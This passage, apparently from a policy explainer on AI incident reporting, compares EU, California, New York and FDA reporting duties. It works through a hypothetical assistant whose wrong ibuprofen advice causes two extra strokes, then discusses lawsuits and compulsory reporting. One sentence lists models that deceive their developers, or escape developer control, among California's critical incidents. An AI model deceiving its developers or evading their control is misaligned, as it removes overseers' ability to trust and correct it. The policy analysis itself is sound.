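
Chatbots could often give children wrong answers and still account for few recorded incidents, because a pupil who learns a false fact from a chatbot will not make the news, while fake nude pictures of her classmates may. Jiao and colleagues say that dependence on chatbots is similarly hard to capture, since it builds up in private and rarely produces an event to report. The 3.5% is also rough, because coders could assign each incident only one main failure and agreed only moderately about which it was.

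Developers and deployers have done little to fill the gaps in press reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database began recording their official responses, hoping to learn details that the press did not have, but very few responses have appeared, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025).

### Who has to report what

A law can make a company report harm that would never reach the news. The main rules differ in whom they cover and in how bad the harm must be:

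| Rule | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national authority | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", to the EU AI Office | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
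| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to the state | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| US medical device rules | Manufacturers, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is necessary |

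The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must tell the provider and the authorities. High-risk systems include AI in some regulated products and AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as deciding who gets public benefits.

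California's critical safety incidents are much rarer. They cover harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Sidhu and colleagues explain that New York first planned to base its reporting requirement on harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, but its amended act adopts California's definition.

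SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act follows in 2027. Article 55 of the AI Act has applied since August 2025. Article 73 was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Providers should check the current consolidated text before relying on any of these dates.

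California's SB 53 requires companies to report AI incidents, but published accounts differ on whether anywhere outside the EU has such a requirement. Jiao and colleagues write that no mandatory channel exists for incidents involving children, while Mengesha and colleagues list California and New York alongside the EU and say that, as of May 2026, no other jurisdiction had AI-specific requirements. Whether other rules belong on that list depends on what counts as AI incident reporting. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content they discover, and even before SB 53, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report collisions.

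### One bad answer, five thousand people

Suppose an assistant tells 5,000 people with high blood pressure that they can safely take ibuprofen every day. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure a little and weaken some of the drugs that lower it, but most people would feel no different. Suppose also that 100 of them would have had a stroke within five years anyway, and that the advice causes two more. Chance could easily move the total by ten in either direction, so even a complete list of strokes would not reveal the problem, and nobody could tell which two patients the assistant had harmed.

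| Rule | Would the provider have to report this? | Would it have to look for it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Not while it knows of no serious incident, and only if the assistant is high-risk | Yes, in general terms, if the assistant is high-risk |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Not unless it links a stroke to the advice | It must keep track of serious incidents, but not explicitly of mild harm |
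| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No |
| US medical device rules | Only if the assistant is a device and the provider learns of a reportable injury or malfunction | Usually only by investigating complaints |

A general assistant is not high-risk in the EU merely because people ask it about their medicines. Software that its maker intends for medical use may qualify, but Article 73 then leaves most harm to health to the EU's separate medical device rules. Under those rules, manufacturers must report a statistically significant rise in non-serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. This duty comes closest to covering this case, but manufacturers would still have to know about the incidents.

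Article 72 is more promising because it requires providers of high-risk systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. However, Mengesha and colleagues note that neither this article nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models specifies how to analyse the data. A provider could count thumbs-down ratings and say that it had monitored its assistant. Expert review of a random sample would find far more problems, but the law leaves the choice of method to the provider.

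The Act also lets any person or organisation complain to a national authority if they have grounds to think that somebody has broken it. The 5,000 users have no such grounds, because they think the answer was right. A charity or a group of pharmacists that had tested the assistant could complain for them, but it would have to show that somebody had broken the Act, and a wrong answer does not necessarily break it.

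Bad advice about painkillers cannot meet California's threshold for catastrophic risk, however many people take it, because it is not one of the few kinds of incident the law lists. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as help with making a biological weapon.

In the United States, the FDA's rules would apply only if the assistant counted as a medical device, which depends largely on what its maker intends it for. Unlike the AI laws, these rules can require a report of a malfunction before it has hurt anybody. If a reviewer found that a device failed to account for warfarin, the manufacturer might have to report this within 30 days as a malfunction likely to cause serious injury. The blood pressure advice is a harder case because each user's risk is so small.

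It is also unclear how many incidents the 5,000 answers would count as, a problem that Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's unsolved ones. Each answer is too slight to report as a separate incident, but together they would be one serious incident involving two strokes.

### Lawsuits as late detectors

Lawsuits can reveal what companies have not reported, but people rarely sue over harm that is small or that they haven't noticed, and none of the 5,000 would sue. Many cases also end without a finding. When a company settles without admitting anything, editors of the AI Incident Database keep the word "alleged", so the public record may never establish what the assistant did.

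State attorneys general can often demand internal documents before they sue, and consumer protection laws commonly let them seek penalties without proving each customer's injury. So in principle, an attorney general could pursue a company over small harms to thousands of people who never complained.

In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant after parents had asked it to delete them, according to Jiao and colleagues. Parents had no easy way to check whether the recordings were gone. Other cases involve harm that is easier to notice. The OECD reports that Iowa's settlement with Meta, over claims that addictive features on its platforms had harmed children's mental health, provides $126 million and requires changes for young users.

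Proving that an assistant gave wrong advice would be harder than proving that a company kept a recording, because an expert has to judge each answer. An attorney general could ask for a company's records of how often its assistant's medical answers were wrong, but a company that had never checked would have none. A court case that relied only on patients who had already come forward would, like the databases, miss harm to those who had not.

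### Should more reports be compulsory?

Some researchers want companies to report every incident, however minor, and near misses too. The main argument, set out by Sidhu and colleagues, is that harms that look trivial one by one can be severe in total, as with the blood pressure advice. Compulsory reports would also come from people with first-hand knowledge. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) proposes a mandatory repository under federal oversight, whose staff could investigate reports, and an anonymous channel for engineers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that the information can also be used to check whether safeguards work and to price insurance.

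The usual objection is the burden on companies and authorities, which is a strong objection to reporting near misses. If an assistant has 100 million conversations a day and gets 1.3% of them wrong, as in the earlier example, a duty to report every wrong answer would produce 1.3 million reports a day, more than any authority could read. Aviation can collect near misses one at a time because there are far fewer of them and pilots usually know when they have had one.

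Most of these duties begin only when the company learns of the harm. A provider that has pharmacists read its conversations will find errors it must report, and so will look worse than a provider that reads nothing. Widening the duty to report without also requiring companies to look for harm would give them more reason not to look. Companies may also ignore the law, as the Quebec hospital apparently did when it became compulsory to report serious drug reactions.

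Wider reporting therefore makes most sense for rates and repeated errors, not for single answers. When the provider discovers the blood pressure advice, it could file one report with the wrong answer, the number of people who received it and what it has done to warn them. A law could require regular checks by outside experts to make such discoveries more likely. Bommasani and colleagues note that a legal threshold can depend on the number of users as well as on computing power. A threshold based on users would suit this purpose better because harm from ordinary advice grows with use.

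For instance, a company whose assistant has more than ten million users might have to let pharmacists grade 2,000 random conversations about medicines every quarter. If 5% of the answers were wrong, the sample would measure that rate to within about one percentage point. If two pharmacists each spent ten minutes on every conversation, the work would take about 670 hours, which a company of that size can afford. Reports of single serious cases would still be needed, because an error that occurred in one medicine conversation out of 5,000 would have a 67% chance of not appearing in the sample.
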